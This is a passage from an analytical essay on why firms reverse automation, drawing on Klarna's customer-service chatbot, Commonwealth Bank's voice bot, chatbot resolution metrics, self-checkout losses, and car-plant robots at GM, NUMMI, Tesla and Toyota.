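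Siemiatkowski explained on the podcast that human agents often had several chats open at once, so customers waited between replies, whereas the bot answered immediately. Much of the gain therefore came from shorter waits, which benefit customers but are not evidence that the answers got better. This overlap between chats also means that a 14-minute chat had never taken 14 minutes of an agent's work.

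Klarna did consider quality. Siemiatkowski said the most important condition was that customers be at least as satisfied as they were with human agents. In a few thousand chats, a bug made it unclear to customers that they were talking to AI. Klarna read the transcripts of this accidental test and thought the AI had done very well. The company has also reported a 25% drop in repeat issues, which is a better sign of quality than speed, since a customer who gets a wrong answer will often come back.

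But the bot was only part of the reason for this improvement. To make it work, Klarna needed manuals detailed enough for someone who knew nothing about the company. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that the old instructions had been poor and that the human agents now had better tools too. A comparison of Klarna before and after the launch therefore measures the combined effect of the bot and the better manuals.

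The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the bot in 2024 and found it "underwhelming". It recited Klarna's documents without making anything up, then quickly passed him to a human. Orosz called it basically a filter in front of customer support.

The 700 agents were contractors at outside firms, and replacing them was worth about $40 million a year to Klarna, or about $57,000 per agent. Siemiatkowski said that as far as he knew nobody had lost their job, because those firms had plenty of other clients. Reuters reported that Klarna's own workforce also shrank, from about 5,000 positions to 3,800 in the year to August 2024.

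### What Klarna brought back

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reported that Klarna was recruiting so that customers could always talk to a person.

The chief executive's remark comes close to stating the second explanation, but he gave no figure for the fall in quality. Fisher (2025), in *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service*, pointed out that the remark seemed to contradict Klarna's earlier reports of steady satisfaction scores, and suggested that either the scores had since fallen or some other measure had worsened.

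When Klarna announced the rehiring, Siemiatkowski said that only two new freelance agents had started. Klarna was testing what he called an "Uber type of setup", in which people in Sweden would choose their own hours and work from home. Pay would start at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably an hour. The company hoped to attract students, professionals, entrepreneurs and some of its own customers.

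Klarna also wanted these recruits to eventually replace the thousands of agents it still used through outside firms, according to CX Dive. To that extent, it was moving work from contractors to its own freelancers without changing the AI's share. Fisher suggested that the motive may have been partly financial, because running customer service in-house can be cheaper.

The bot was still handling two thirds of inquiries. A spokesperson told Ivanova that "we're very much still AI-first" and that Klarna would still not replace employees who left, except for the freelance service agents. The promise of a human for anyone who wanted one was also a smaller change than it seemed, because Siemiatkowski had said in 2024 that some customers would always prefer people and that human agents weren't going away soon. Klarna looks more like a firm that kept the bot and added a few people than one that gave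 jobs back to people, as it is usually described.

In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025). Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, said that Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI. The agent figure had risen 22%, from 700 to 853, while Klarna's customer base grew 28% over 2025. The assistant may therefore have been answering the same kinds of question for more people, without getting better at the hard ones.

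Klarna's accounts don't show a sizeable return to human staff. In the last quarter of 2025, it spent $51 million on customer service and operations, 10% more than a year earlier, while the value of purchases through Klarna rose by 32%. At constant exchange rates, the increases were 2% and 23%. Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026), the source of these figures, also shows its headcount 49% below the level at the end of 2022.

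In the second quarter of 2026, however, Klarna (2026) reported customer service and operations costs of $58 million, up from $51 million a year earlier. These costs rose about 14%, while purchases rose 18% and active consumers rose 8%, so the cost per active consumer rose roughly 5%. Klarna may have started to spend more on human service. But the figure also includes operations, exchange rates may have affected it, and customers who use Klarna more often probably have more questions.

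Klarna's customer totals don't show whether poor service drove people away. Klarna had 122 million active customers in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026), up from 92 million at the end of 2024. But Klarna counts anyone who has used it in the past 12 months, so a customer who leaves in January stays in the figures until the next January. It also added hundreds of thousands of merchants, who bring new customers. The total could therefore rise every quarter even if customers with billing disputes were leaving.

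### Commonwealth Bank's 45 roles

Commonwealth Bank of Australia relied on a simpler measure, the number of calls. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service roles after introducing an AI voice bot. According to Ars Technica, the bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

The Finance Sector Union says in *WIN* that its members called this "an outright lie". They reported that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank would not be open about call volumes. In August the bank withdrew the cuts.

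Both sides could be right about the calls. If the bot answered 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more for other reasons, the staff would be busier than before, though less busy than without the bot. But some of the extra calls might have come from people the bot had failed to help. The management writer John Seddon calls this "failure demand", meaning contacts that happen only because the firm didn't solve the problem the first time. A firm that only counts calls can't tell these from new business.

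Even if the bank's figure was right, it was a weak reason to cut 45 roles. It is equivalent to 44 calls per role per week, or about nine a day. Someone who only took calls would have to spend most of an hour on each to fill a working day. Perhaps the calls were unusually long, or the bank had other reasons for the cuts that it didn't give.

A spokesperson told Information Age that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", that the assessment was wrong and that the roles were not redundant. The bank apologised, said it should have been more thorough, and promised to review its internal processes. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* reported that the bank let the 45 people keep their roles, move elsewhere in the bank or leave.

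This statement doesn't mention call volumes or how well the bot worked. According to the union, management admitted something more specific, that it hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for several months. The bank doesn't concede in either version that the bot gave poor service or that the bank had misled anyone.

The bank had about 2,400 contact centre staff, so the cuts would have affected less than 2% of them. It neglected its staff's workload, and nobody has published figures on what happened to its customers. The case is therefore better evidence that firms act on the wrong number than that they sacrifice quality.

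### What counts as "resolved"

Many firms judge a bot by the share of contacts it resolves. How well that share measures quality depends largely on how the firm counts customers who close the chat without saying anything more.

Intercom sells a bot named Fin and has charged businesses 99 cents per resolution. A resolution is confirmed when the customer indicates that the answer was satisfactory, and assumed when the customer leaves after the bot's last answer without asking for more help. A conversation can therefore count as resolved when the customer gave up in frustration.

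Zendesk, a competitor, has also charged by resolution. After a chat has been inactive for a set period, 72 hours by default, Zendesk uses a language model to judge whether the bot dealt with the request. This should exclude chats in which the bot plainly didn't answer the question. But the model has only the transcript, so it may well approve an answer that was relevant, polite and wrong. For example, the bot might promise a refund, and the customer might not discover until a week later that it hasn't arrived.

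An older measure, containment, is looser than either. It is the share of contacts that never reach a human agent, so everyone who gives up counts as a success. A firm could raise its containment rate by hiding the button for reaching a person.

In a hypothetical set of 100 chats, 40 customers confirm that the bot's answer helped, 35 ask for a human, and 25 leave without doing either. If the firm counts the silent customers as resolved, its resolution rate is 65%. If ten of those 25 had given up, the true rate is 55%, but the firm can't tell this from its own reports.

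Vendors count silent customers' cases as resolved partly because most people who get what they came for don't stay to confirm it, so counting only confirmed resolutions would give a figure that is much too low. Charging per resolution is also better for the buyer than charging per message, which would reward the vendor for longer conversations. But it gives the vendor a financial interest in counting silent customers' cases as resolved, and a manager who has promised savings from the bot has the same interest.

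Customer surveys give a less flattering picture. In a survey that the research firm Gartner published in 2023, customers said chatbots had resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Most of those chatbots were older and weaker than the ones firms use now, so the percentages are out of date. The gap between easy and hard requests matters more here, because a firm that has only an overall resolution rate can't see it.

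Repeat contacts are a useful check, and Klarna was right to report them. But they miss customers who decide that a $12 refund isn't worth another attempt.

### Self-checkout

Supermarkets had the same problem long before chatbots. A store that installs self-checkout can see the saving on cashiers in its next payroll. Theft and scanning mistakes show up only when someone counts the stock and finds less than the records list. Retailers call this gap shrink. It also includes damaged goods, suppliers' mistakes and theft by staff, so a stock count alone can't show which losses happened at self-checkout.

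The criminologists Adrian Beck and Matt Hopkins got closer in 2016 with audits of about a million shopping trips in which customers scanned their own goods. Customers failed to scan about $850,000 of the $21 million worth of goods, or 4%. They used handheld scanners or their phones as they shopped, which probably makes it easier to miss an item than at a fixed machine with an attendant nearby. Beck looked at fixed machines in a 2018 study for the retail group ECR, and estimated that a store with 55% to 60% of its transactions at self-checkout could expect losses about 31% higher.

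The two studies lead to different conclusions about whether self-checkout pays. Suppose a cashier costs $20 an hour and takes three minutes to serve a customer with $40 of groceries. The labour comes to $1, or 2.5% of the sale. Retailers commonly lose around 1.5% of sales to shrink, so a loss of 4% is 2.5 points more than usual and cancels the whole saving. A 31% increase in shrink is only about half a point of the store's sales, so the labour saved would comfortably cover both an attendant's wages and the losses from shoppers' mistakes and thefts.

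In 2024 the American discount chain Dollar General removed self-checkout from about 12,000 stores, mainly because of shrink. In the second quarter of its 2025 financial year, shrink as a share of sales was more than a percentage point lower than a year before. The company attributed part of the drop to the removal, but it had also been cutting its stock and trying to reduce staff turnover, which probably helped too.

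Booths, a supermarket chain in northern England, removed the machines from all but two of its 28 stores in 2023 and gave a different reason. It said customers found them slow, unreliable and impersonal. Booths sells to fairly well-off shoppers who may choose it for the service, so losing a customer costs it more than it would cost a discounter.

Most big supermarkets have kept self-checkout and tried to reduce the losses. Target, for example, limited it to ten items in most of its stores in March 2024. This fits the second explanation, because a firm that has learned to measure the damage can often fix it more cheaply than by going back to cashiers. Self-checkout is also an imperfect parallel to a chatbot, because customers do most of the cashier's work themselves, and nobody's accounts include the time they spend on it either.

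### Firms that track satisfaction

An obvious objection is that firms aren't careless enough to ignore quality. Most large companies survey their customers, and Klarna made satisfaction a condition of launching its bot. In Klarna's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Siemiatkowski says that the company interviews more than 200 consumers a week and has an impressive net promoter score, which is based on how likely customers say they are to recommend a firm. Klarna should therefore have noticed if quality had collapsed.

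This reply is convincing against the crude version of the explanation, in which managers look only at cost, but less so against a version in which they look at averages. Suppose human agents score 80 out of 100 for satisfaction on both easy and hard contacts. A bot that scores 88 on the easy two thirds and 64 on the hard third also averages 80. The firm would correctly report that satisfaction had held steady, even though a third of customers had a much worse experience.

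Comparing the bot's scores with those of the remaining human agents has another flaw. The bot hands the cases it can't handle to the agents, so they get angrier customers and more tangled problems. If the bot and the agents then get the same score, the agents are probably doing better work. Surveys also miss many of the customers who gave up, because they are unlikely to answer a questionnaire.

Critics of automation usually assert the losses without measuring them. Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told CX Dive that Klarna's customers had increasingly voiced frustration, but the article gives no figures for this. It does cite a survey by Five9, in which 86% of customers considered empathy and human connection more important than a quick response, and one by Verint, in which more than two thirds had had a bad experience with a chatbot. Both companies sell software to call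 centres. People who say they value empathy may still prefer a two-minute answer to a 14-minute one when they only want to know when a payment is due.

Siemiatkowski's admission is better evidence, because it was embarrassing and he had access to the data. But he was announcing a new service at the time, and a chief executive has a reason to tell customers that the company will now invest in quality.

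A firm could find out by sending customers at random to a bot or a person, recording whether each problem was easy or hard, and checking a year later which customers had left. In the invented example, it would need about 1,140 contacts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between losing 2% and losing 4% at the usual 5% threshold. A smaller difference would take more contacts. A company like Klarna should have enough customers, since its bot handled that many chats in less than an hour during its first month.

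## Explanation three: the organisation was not ready

A firm can know exactly what a job involves, measure the results well, and still fail to automate it. Suppose a robot fits rubber seals to car doors, and one seal in twenty arrives from the supplier slightly too long. A worker would trim it and carry on, but the robot jams. According to the third explanation, managers are at fault for accepting bad seals, because the robot can fit good ones.

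This view comes mainly from research on lean production, the way of running a factory that Toyota pioneered. The best evidence for it is from car plants, where researchers have compared labour hours and defects across dozens of factories with different machines and managers.

### Stabilise first, automate second

Mass-production plants keep buffers, such as large stocks of parts, repair areas and spare workers, in case something goes wrong. MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing*, explain that buffers cost money and hide problems. When a part doesn't fit, workers can take another from the storeroom without finding out why. A lean plant keeps its buffers small, so that a problem soon stops the line, and it trains its workers to trace the cause.

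Lean production has a rule about when to automate. Toyota says that people must first do the work by hand, removing waste and inconsistency until anyone could do it, and learn to tell when something has gone wrong. Only then should engineers build the work into a machine. Planet Lean reports that Toyota had compiled its "Steps to Jidoka" (automation with a human touch) by the late 1960s, and that the first step involves no automation.

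Some arithmetic shows why the order matters. If a line has 50 stations and no stock between them, it stops whenever one of them stops. If each station works 99% of the time and they fail independently, the whole line runs for

$0.99^{50} \approx 61\%$

of the time. At 99.9% per station, it runs 95% of the time. A robot that seems nearly perfect in a trial can therefore cripple a line. People are more forgiving here, because a worker who drops a bolt picks up another one.

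MacDuffie and Krafcik add that in mass production, the vendor or a team of specialists usually installs a new machine and fixes its faults, then takes what it has learned to the next plant. Lean plants often give this job to the workers who will run the machine. Japanese plants call the improvements that follow "giving wisdom to the machine".

The rule can slow a firm down, since perfecting the manual process takes time, and a bolder competitor may automate first. The best process for people may also be the wrong one for robots, which can easily lift a seat but can't easily lean in through a door opening. A firm that always starts from manual work might never think of redesigning the car to suit the robots.

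### What General Motors spent

Roger Smith became chairman of General Motors (GM) in 1981, when Japanese car makers were taking its customers with small, reliable cars. He thought robots would let GM catch up. The company had 302 in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by the end of the decade, according to Assembly Magazine.

Estimates of GM's spending differ by a factor of two. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) gives more than $45 billion for acquisitions and automation from 1980 to 1985. Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016) gives $90 billion over ten years.

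A remark by GM's finance chief probably explains the difference. Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution* quotes him as saying in 1986 that GM had spent $45 billion since 1980 "on the automotive business", which would include new models and ordinary tools. He expected another $34.7 billion from 1986 to 1989. The total is roughly $80 billion for the decade, so the $90 billion looks like nearly everything GM invested, including spending unrelated to robots.

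Tuck nevertheless says that most of the money went on factory automation. But GM's showpiece plant at Hamtramck, in Detroit, cost $500 million, according to the University of Texas's *GM's Plants*, so $45 billion would have paid for 90 such plants. GM certainly spent heavily on automation, but the figure of "$45 billion on robots" is almost certainly wrong.

### What went wrong at Hamtramck

Hamtramck opened in 1985 with 260 robots and 50 automated guided vehicles (driverless carriers). The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reports that GM wanted such vehicles to replace the fixed assembly line by carrying each partly built car from one work station to the next. A station could then hold back a faulty car without delaying the others, and GM could change the layout by reprogramming the carriers. The plan made sense given the arithmetic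 above, because one stopped station would no longer stop the plant.

The guided vehicles kept breaking down. University of Texas' *Results* reports that robots smashed into cars and fitted the wrong equipment, and that the plant was still running at half its capacity a year after it opened. The monitoring computers produced more data than the workers had time to read, so nobody adjusted the robots soon enough. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* cites the car industry analyst Maryann Keller for the most famous failure, in which the painting robots sprayed each other. She also described lines standing still for hours while technicians debugged the software.

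It is hard to say what work GM gave back to people. Lean Blog reports that it sent some cars to an old Cadillac plant for repainting. Hamtramck's manager, Larry Tibbitts, told IndustryWeek that simply removing the unproved and misapplied technology had improved production. By November 1986, GM was also scaling back its plans for other plants. But Hamtramck kept using robots, and GM didn't hire large numbers of workers to replace them. In 1991 it announced that it would eliminate 74,000 jobs. In the terms used here, GM made a partial reversal by simplifying an ambitious system.

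Tibbitts credited the plant's recovery mostly to employee involvement. Discrepancies per vehicle fell by 73% between 1986 and 1991. Some of that fall would probably have come with practice anyway, given how badly the plant had started, but the improvement still suggests the workers had been able to raise quality all along.

### NUMMI

GM had a much cheaper success in California with New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture with Toyota in GM's old Fremont plant, which GM had closed two years before. The plant had been one of GM's least productive. More than 20% of its workers were often absent without excuse, and it had a backlog of over 1,000 grievances.

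Toyota, which ran the new plant, rehired the entire union hierarchy. When production began, 99% of the assembly workers and 75% of the skilled trades workers were former Fremont employees, according to Helper and Henderson. The buildings were the same apart from a new stamping plant, and the machines were not much different. Yet NUMMI made almost twice as many vehicles with the same labour force, as *Faster Better Cheaper in the History of Manufacturing* reports, and its quality was close to that of Toyota's plants in Japan.

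A separate comparison by Paul Adler and Robert Cole put NUMMI at 21 hours of work per car. Volvo's Uddevalla plant in Sweden, which had replaced the assembly line with small teams, needed 40, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint*.

NUMMI comes unusually close to an experiment in which only the management changes. Toyota also designed the car, though, and some cars are easier to build than others. The workers had just lost their jobs once and may have tried harder to keep them the second time. But these differences would not easily explain a doubling of output.

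NUMMI shows that GM could have achieved much of what it wanted without the robots. *Failure Reasons*, from the University of Texas, says NUMMI was as productive as GM's high-tech plants. NUMMI doesn't show that Hamtramck's robots would have worked if Toyota had run them, because nobody tested that.

### The assembly plant study

According to Tuck, GM made 11.7 cars per employee in 1986, compared with 16.1 at Ford and 57.7 at Toyota. Part of the gap arose because GM made over two thirds of its own parts, so its workforce included many people whose equivalents at other car makers worked for suppliers.

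John Krafcik, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted a fairer comparison. He began in 1986 with four plants: GM's old Fremont plant, its Framingham plant in Massachusetts, NUMMI, and Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan. Even after his adjustments, Framingham took nearly twice as many hours per car as Takaoka. The project grew into the International Assembly Plant Study, which covered 70 plants in 16 countries.

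*The International Assembly Plant Study* (MacDuffie and Pil, 2012) counted the hours of everyone in the plant, including managers and maintenance staff, but only for activities that almost every assembly plant performs. It then adjusted the hours for the size of the car, its options and the number of welds. To measure quality, it used JD Power's survey of new owners and kept only the faults that an assembly plant can control, such as water leaks and bad paint.

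On this measure, Japanese plants in Japan took 16.8 hours per car in 1989–90, American-owned plants in North America took 24.9, and European-owned plants in Europe took 35.3. Critics objected that the adjustments were imperfect, especially the one for how easy a car is to assemble. MacDuffie and Pil concede the point about design, but reply that even an error of 10% to 20% would leave a large gap. Plants within Japan ranged from 13.2 to 25.9 hours, which also makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to national culture.

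MacDuffie and Krafcik used these data to test whether machines do more good in lean plants. They took 62 plants that made ordinary cars, and scored each for how lean it was and for the share of its production steps that machines performed. Splitting the plants at the average on both scores gave four groups:

| Type of plant | Hours per car | Defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Mass production, less automated | 41 | 104 |
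| Mass production, more automated | 30 | 79 |
| Lean, less automated | 35 | 73 |
| Lean, more automated | 22 | 49 |

Plants that were both lean and highly automated did best by a wide margin. MacDuffie and Krafcik conclude that a plant has to be lean to use a high level of automation effectively.

The averages support a weaker claim. More automated plants took 11 fewer hours per car under mass production and 13 fewer under lean production, so the extra benefit of being lean was two hours. They also had 25 fewer defects under mass production and 24 fewer under lean production, so being lean brought no extra benefit for defects. If machines were wasted on badly run plants, the first two rows of the table would be much the same. The correlation between automation and hours supports the paper's theory more strongly, at −0.79 in the lean plants and −0.56 in the others.

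Fewer hours don't mean the machines paid for themselves, either. A step a robot performs takes no assembly labour by definition, and the study left out what the robot cost. A mass-production plant could save 11 hours per car and still lose money on the investment.

Differences in quality are better evidence for the lean view. Plants that needed few hours but had poor quality automated about 32% of their steps and scored 35 out of 100 for leanness. Plants that did well on both hours and quality automated about 30% and scored 54. The six best plants, all Japanese-run, automated only slightly more, at 36%, but scored 82. Once a plant had a moderate amount of machinery, its organisation seems to have made more difference than adding machines.

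The study provides little evidence for the rule that a plant should stabilise its process before automating. It compared plants at a single point in time, so it couldn't show which had become lean before they automated. MacDuffie and Krafcik say the best companies did it in that order, but they base this on their observations of the industry.

### Why GM could not copy what it saw

GM owned half of NUMMI and could send as many managers there as it liked. One executive ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make his own plant look the same. Yet GM took more than 20 years to adopt Toyota's practices, and by then it was close to bankruptcy.

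Helper and Henderson think the reason is that Toyota's methods relied on what economists call relational contracts, which are agreements about matters of judgement. Nobody can fully spell out such an agreement in advance or prove afterwards that someone broke it. People keep these agreements because they expect to gain from dealing with each other in future.

Their main example is the andon cord, which a worker pulls to call for help with a problem and, if necessary, to stop the line. Stopping the line for a popular model could cost $10,000 a minute. The firm cannot write a rule for exactly when that is worthwhile, so it has to trust the worker's judgement, and the worker has to trust that nobody will punish an honest mistake. At some GM plants, managers installed the cord and then shouted at people who pulled it.

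GM had trouble with what Helper and Henderson call credibility. Suppose, using invented numbers, that workers' suggestions save a plant $10 million a year. The manager could instead use what the workers have revealed to cut jobs, which would save $25 million once but end the suggestions. A manager who expects to stay for five years gains more by keeping the jobs, but one who will leave after two gains more by cutting them. The workers can't tell which kind of manager they have, so it is safest to keep their suggestions to themselves.

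GM's workers had good reason to be suspicious. In 1984 the company said it wanted a new union contract to allow teamwork, but a leaked memo then suggested it planned to use the contract to reduce its workforce. NUMMI made its promises believable by keeping them even when doing so was expensive. In 1987 and 1988, when the plant was running below 65% of capacity, it sent workers to training classes and laid off nobody.

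The other problem was clarity. GM's people had to understand what they were agreeing to. At a GM parts plant in Trenton, New Jersey, managers asked for suggestions in 1990 and trained workers to chart defects. The workers produced many suggestions and charts, but management had assigned nobody to read them, and the workers soon gave up.

This account relies heavily on interviews and recollections, and Helper and Henderson admit that they can't separate the effects of credibility and clarity. But it explains why GM was willing to wait years for a return on robots but not on trust, which a story about short-sighted managers can't. GM didn't see, or couldn't explain to its own people, why building trust deserved the same patience.

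### Tesla's Model 3 line

Thirty years later, Tesla tried to automate even more of a car plant. It planned to make 5,000 Model 3 electric cars a week in the former NUMMI building in Fremont, California. In the third quarter of 2017 it made 260 in total. By the end of March 2018 it had reached 2,020 in a week, against a target of 2,500 (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*).

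Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in April that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated". Tesla had built a "crazy complex network of conveyor belts" for the Model 3, but it didn't work and the company got rid of it.

In its May letter to shareholders, Tesla (2018) admitted to "adding too much automation too quickly". It had gone back to manual or partly manual work on portions of the battery module line, part of the system that moved materials, and two of the nearly 50 steps in general assembly. Tesla described this as temporary, until full automation could take over again. It also said that automation had succeeded in most of the plant, including body welding, and had spared workers awkward jobs such as installing seats. Tesla had an obvious interest in saying so, but the small number of assembly steps it reversed suggests that it hadn't given up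 on robots.

The best-known failure was a Tesla robot that Musk called "flufferbot". It was supposed to use a vision system to pick up fibreglass mats and place them on top of the battery pack. On the *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Musk said that it often failed to pick up the mat or put it somewhere random, which kept stopping the line. He said human hands were "way better" at this. He then asked whether the car needed the mat at all. Tesla tested cars with and without it, found no difference in cabin noise, and concluded the part was unnecessary.

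This story is an example of the lean rule, because Tesla had automated a step before checking whether it was waste. People like to tell it as a victory for human workers, but in the end the step didn't need to be done by hand either. Similarly, Tesla had punched a hole for a front motor into every battery pack, then sealed it with a plate on cars that had no front motor.

### The cost per car

Even if Tesla's robots had worked, they might have been a bad investment. Business Insider's *The robots are killing Tesla* reproduces an estimate by Max Warburton and Toni Sacconaghi, analysts at the research firm Bernstein. They assumed that final assembly takes 10 hours of labour per car and that Tesla could remove half of it, but would then need an hour of a skilled engineer's time to keep the robots running. The plant also seemed to have cost $4,000 more than a normal one for each car of yearly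 capacity, and they spread this extra cost over seven years of production.

| Effect of the automation | Dollars per car |
|---|---|
| Assembly labour saved (5 hours at $30) | +150 |
| Robot engineer (1 hour at $100) | −100 |
| Extra depreciation ($4,000 over 7 years) | −571 |
| Total | −521 |

Assembly workers would have to cost about $134 an hour for Tesla to break even. That figure assumes a plant at full capacity. Just before a planned shutdown in April 2018, the line was making 2,270 cars a week. If output had stayed at that level, the extra depreciation would have been about $1,260 per car.

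These figures are rough, because few outsiders had seen the line and the $4,000 covers the whole plant while the savings come only from final assembly. Tesla's finance chief said that at 5,000 cars a week, total depreciation would be well below $2,000 a car and lower than at most competitors. That is hard to reconcile with Bernstein's view that Tesla had spent about twice as much on capacity as other car makers.

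The calculation also doesn't explain why Tesla removed any robots. Once it had bought them, the $571 was spent whether or not it kept them, and the remaining $50 was a reason to keep them running. The stoppages are a better explanation. Suppose each car brings in $5,000 more than its parts and labour cost, and the firm can sell every car it makes. (Tesla had more than 450,000 reservations.) A robot that saves $50 a car is worth switching off if it reduces the line's output by more than about 1%.

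### "So-so" technologies

Economists call a technology "so-so" if it replaces a lot of labour but saves little money. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, distinguish two effects of automation on the demand for workers. The displacement effect reduces demand because machines take over tasks. The productivity effect raises demand when automation makes production cheaper, since firms can then expand and hire people for the tasks that remain. A so-so technology has a large displacement effect and a small productivity effect. This is most likely when wages were already low and the machine is only slightly better than the workers it replaces.

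Tesla's robots, as Bernstein describes them, are worse than so-so because they lose money. If the extra capital had cost $300 per car of yearly capacity instead of $4,000, depreciation would have come to $43 a car and Tesla would have gained $7. The robots would still have removed five hours of assembly work and added one hour of engineering. A $7 saving would hardly lower the car's price or increase sales, so few of the displaced workers would find new jobs through Tesla's growth. A robot that did the same work for $20 in total would save $130 a car and give Tesla much more reason to expand.

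Acemoglu and Restrepo study why employment across the whole economy can fall even when the machines are unimpressive. For a single firm, their idea suggests that automation is more likely to be reversed when it gains the firm little. If the gain is $7 a car, five more minutes of the engineer's time would wipe it out. A poorly organised firm can easily lose five minutes, so the same machine may pay in one plant and not in another. If the gain were $130, even a quite badly run firm could still make money from the machine.

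### Was the firm unready, or was the work too hard?

Almost any failure can be blamed on an unready organisation, because every organisation has some untidy process. A warning given before the failure is more convincing than a diagnosis made afterwards. Lean Blog recounts how Susumu Uchikawa, a Toyota adviser, warned that GM was overloading Hamtramck with untested automation and a new workforce. His warning would be more convincing still if we knew how many plants had ignored similar warnings and done well.

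The Bernstein analysts diagnosed two problems at Tesla. They said that Japanese car makers get the process right before bringing in robots, which matches the third explanation. But Quartz's *How Tesla "shot itself in the foot" by hyper-automating Model 3 production* (2018) also quotes them as saying that robots don't notice crooked threads, bolts that don't quite fit or defective seals, and that "humans are really good at this". That matches the first explanation, since an assembly manual is unlikely to explain how to cope with a bad bolt.

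They also said that automation is "statistically inversely correlated to quality". But the assembly plant study, which came from the MIT programme where Warburton had once worked, found fewer defects in more automated plants. Warburton may have meant final assembly in particular, where even in 2018 most plants automated less than 5% of the tasks.

A lean engineer and someone who believes in unwritten work can both explain why a robot jams on crooked threads. The engineer would blame the supplier, and say that once it makes straight threads, nobody needs the skill of coping with crooked ones. The other would reply that parts always vary, and that the supplier's own workers probably use unwritten skills to keep the threads straight.

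A firm could test this explanation by recording each time a worker has to step in when the machine fails, and why. Suppose this happens 100 times in a shift, and the firm then gets better parts from its suppliers, corrects its data and trains its technicians, but leaves the machine alone. If the number falls to five, the organisation was the problem. If it only falls to 60, and the workers can't explain how they dealt with those failures, the job probably involved skills that the machine lacked. The firm should decide beforehand what counts as ready, for example that 95% of cars come off the line without needing repairs, because otherwise it can always say that it needed one more round of improvements.

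The assembly plant study compared plants with similar amounts of automation, but not with identical robots doing identical tasks. An even better test would be to put the same machine into a well-run plant and a badly run one.

Without such tests, the details of each failure are the best guide. Hamtramck's computers instructed robots to put parts on the wrong cars, which was not a failure to reproduce a human skill. Tesla's trouble with fibreglass mats is closer to the first explanation, because people can pick up floppy things but can't easily describe how, though Tesla solved the problem by removing the part. The third explanation also involves some unwritten work, since knowing when to pull the andon cord took judgement that GM's managers could not photograph.

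Telling an unready firm from an immature technology is harder still. *On the Chevy Volt production line*, a visitor's account in Machine Design, reports that guided vehicles were commonplace at Hamtramck by the time the plant was building the Chevrolet Volt. GM had learned a great deal about running a factory by then, but the vehicles had also had 25 years to improve.

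## Explanation four: the technology came too early

Guided vehicles kept breaking down when the Hamtramck plant was new, but they later became ordinary equipment there. Supporters of the fourth explanation expect many reversals to end this way. A firm tries a machine before it is good enough, goes back to people, learns from the attempt, and tries again when the machine has improved. If this explanation is right, a reversal is only a pause and is poor evidence about who will do the work in ten years.

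### Toyota's piston line

The best case is Kamigo, a Toyota engine plant in Japan. On one of its smaller lines, workers fitted pistons to the rods that connect them to the crankshaft, then sent them to the main line. Toyota first tried to put robots on this line in 2008, according to Toyota Times' *How Automation, Digitalization & Diversity Drive the Kamigo Plant's Evolution* (2025), an article in the company's own magazine. Toyota then went back to manual work because the engine plants it was opening around the world lacked skilled maintenance staff.

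Employees developed hand tools and jigs (devices that hold a part in position) that made manual assembly two or three times as efficient, and Toyota copied this manual line abroad. In January 2025 robots took over the line at Kamigo, replacing its three operators. The years of manual work had been useful. Daisuke Saito, a team leader, told Toyota Times that robots need "the sense and instincts of a human worker". The robot arm, for example, tilts slightly when it picks up a part, as people do.

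Toyota tried automation, retreated, learned and returned over 17 years. But the obstacle was a shortage of technicians, which fits the third explanation better, and Toyota doesn't blame the robots for the retreat. It is also unclear whether better robots brought about the return. They must have improved in 17 years, but Japan's birth rate has also fallen and young people are avoiding factory jobs. The same robot may become worth buying when workers are harder to find.

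The jigs may have delayed the return to automation. If they doubled efficiency, three operators could do work that had taken six, so robots in 2025 replaced half as many operators as they would have in 2008. Kamigo still has no other line that runs entirely without operators.

### Back at Hamtramck

GM has also installed new robots at a plant where its earlier ones failed. Factory Zero, which makes electric trucks, is the old Hamtramck plant under a new name (GM, *Factory ZERO, Our First Fully Dedicated EV Assembly Plant*). In June 2026, *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City* (Weber, 2026) reported that GM had equipped the plant with more than 50 collaborative robots, which are arms designed to work next to people. They attach body panels, according to Audacy's *GM lays off 1K workers, adds 50 robots*.

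The robots came after several rounds of layoffs:

- **Summer 2025.** GM furloughed 3,400 workers at the plant. In October it planned to bring back about 2,200 of them in January, as Bloomberg's *GM Temporarily Cuts 5,500 Workers Amid EV Pressure (Correct)* (2025) reported.
- **October 2025.** GM cut about 1,200 jobs there, a month after a $7,500 federal tax credit for buyers of electric cars ended. It cited slower adoption of electric vehicles and changing regulation, according to Associated Press' *GM lays off 1,700 workers at plants in Michigan and Ohio* (2025).
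- **March 2026.** GM stopped production for what it said would be about four weeks, which affected 1,300 workers. It had called none of them back by late June, according to Ars Technica's *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* (2026).

James Cotton, president of the union local at the plant, said members were "disgusted" and that GM could have brought some of them back instead of installing robots. GM says the job cuts had nothing to do with the robots, and that it installed them to improve safety and ergonomics and keep the plant competitive.

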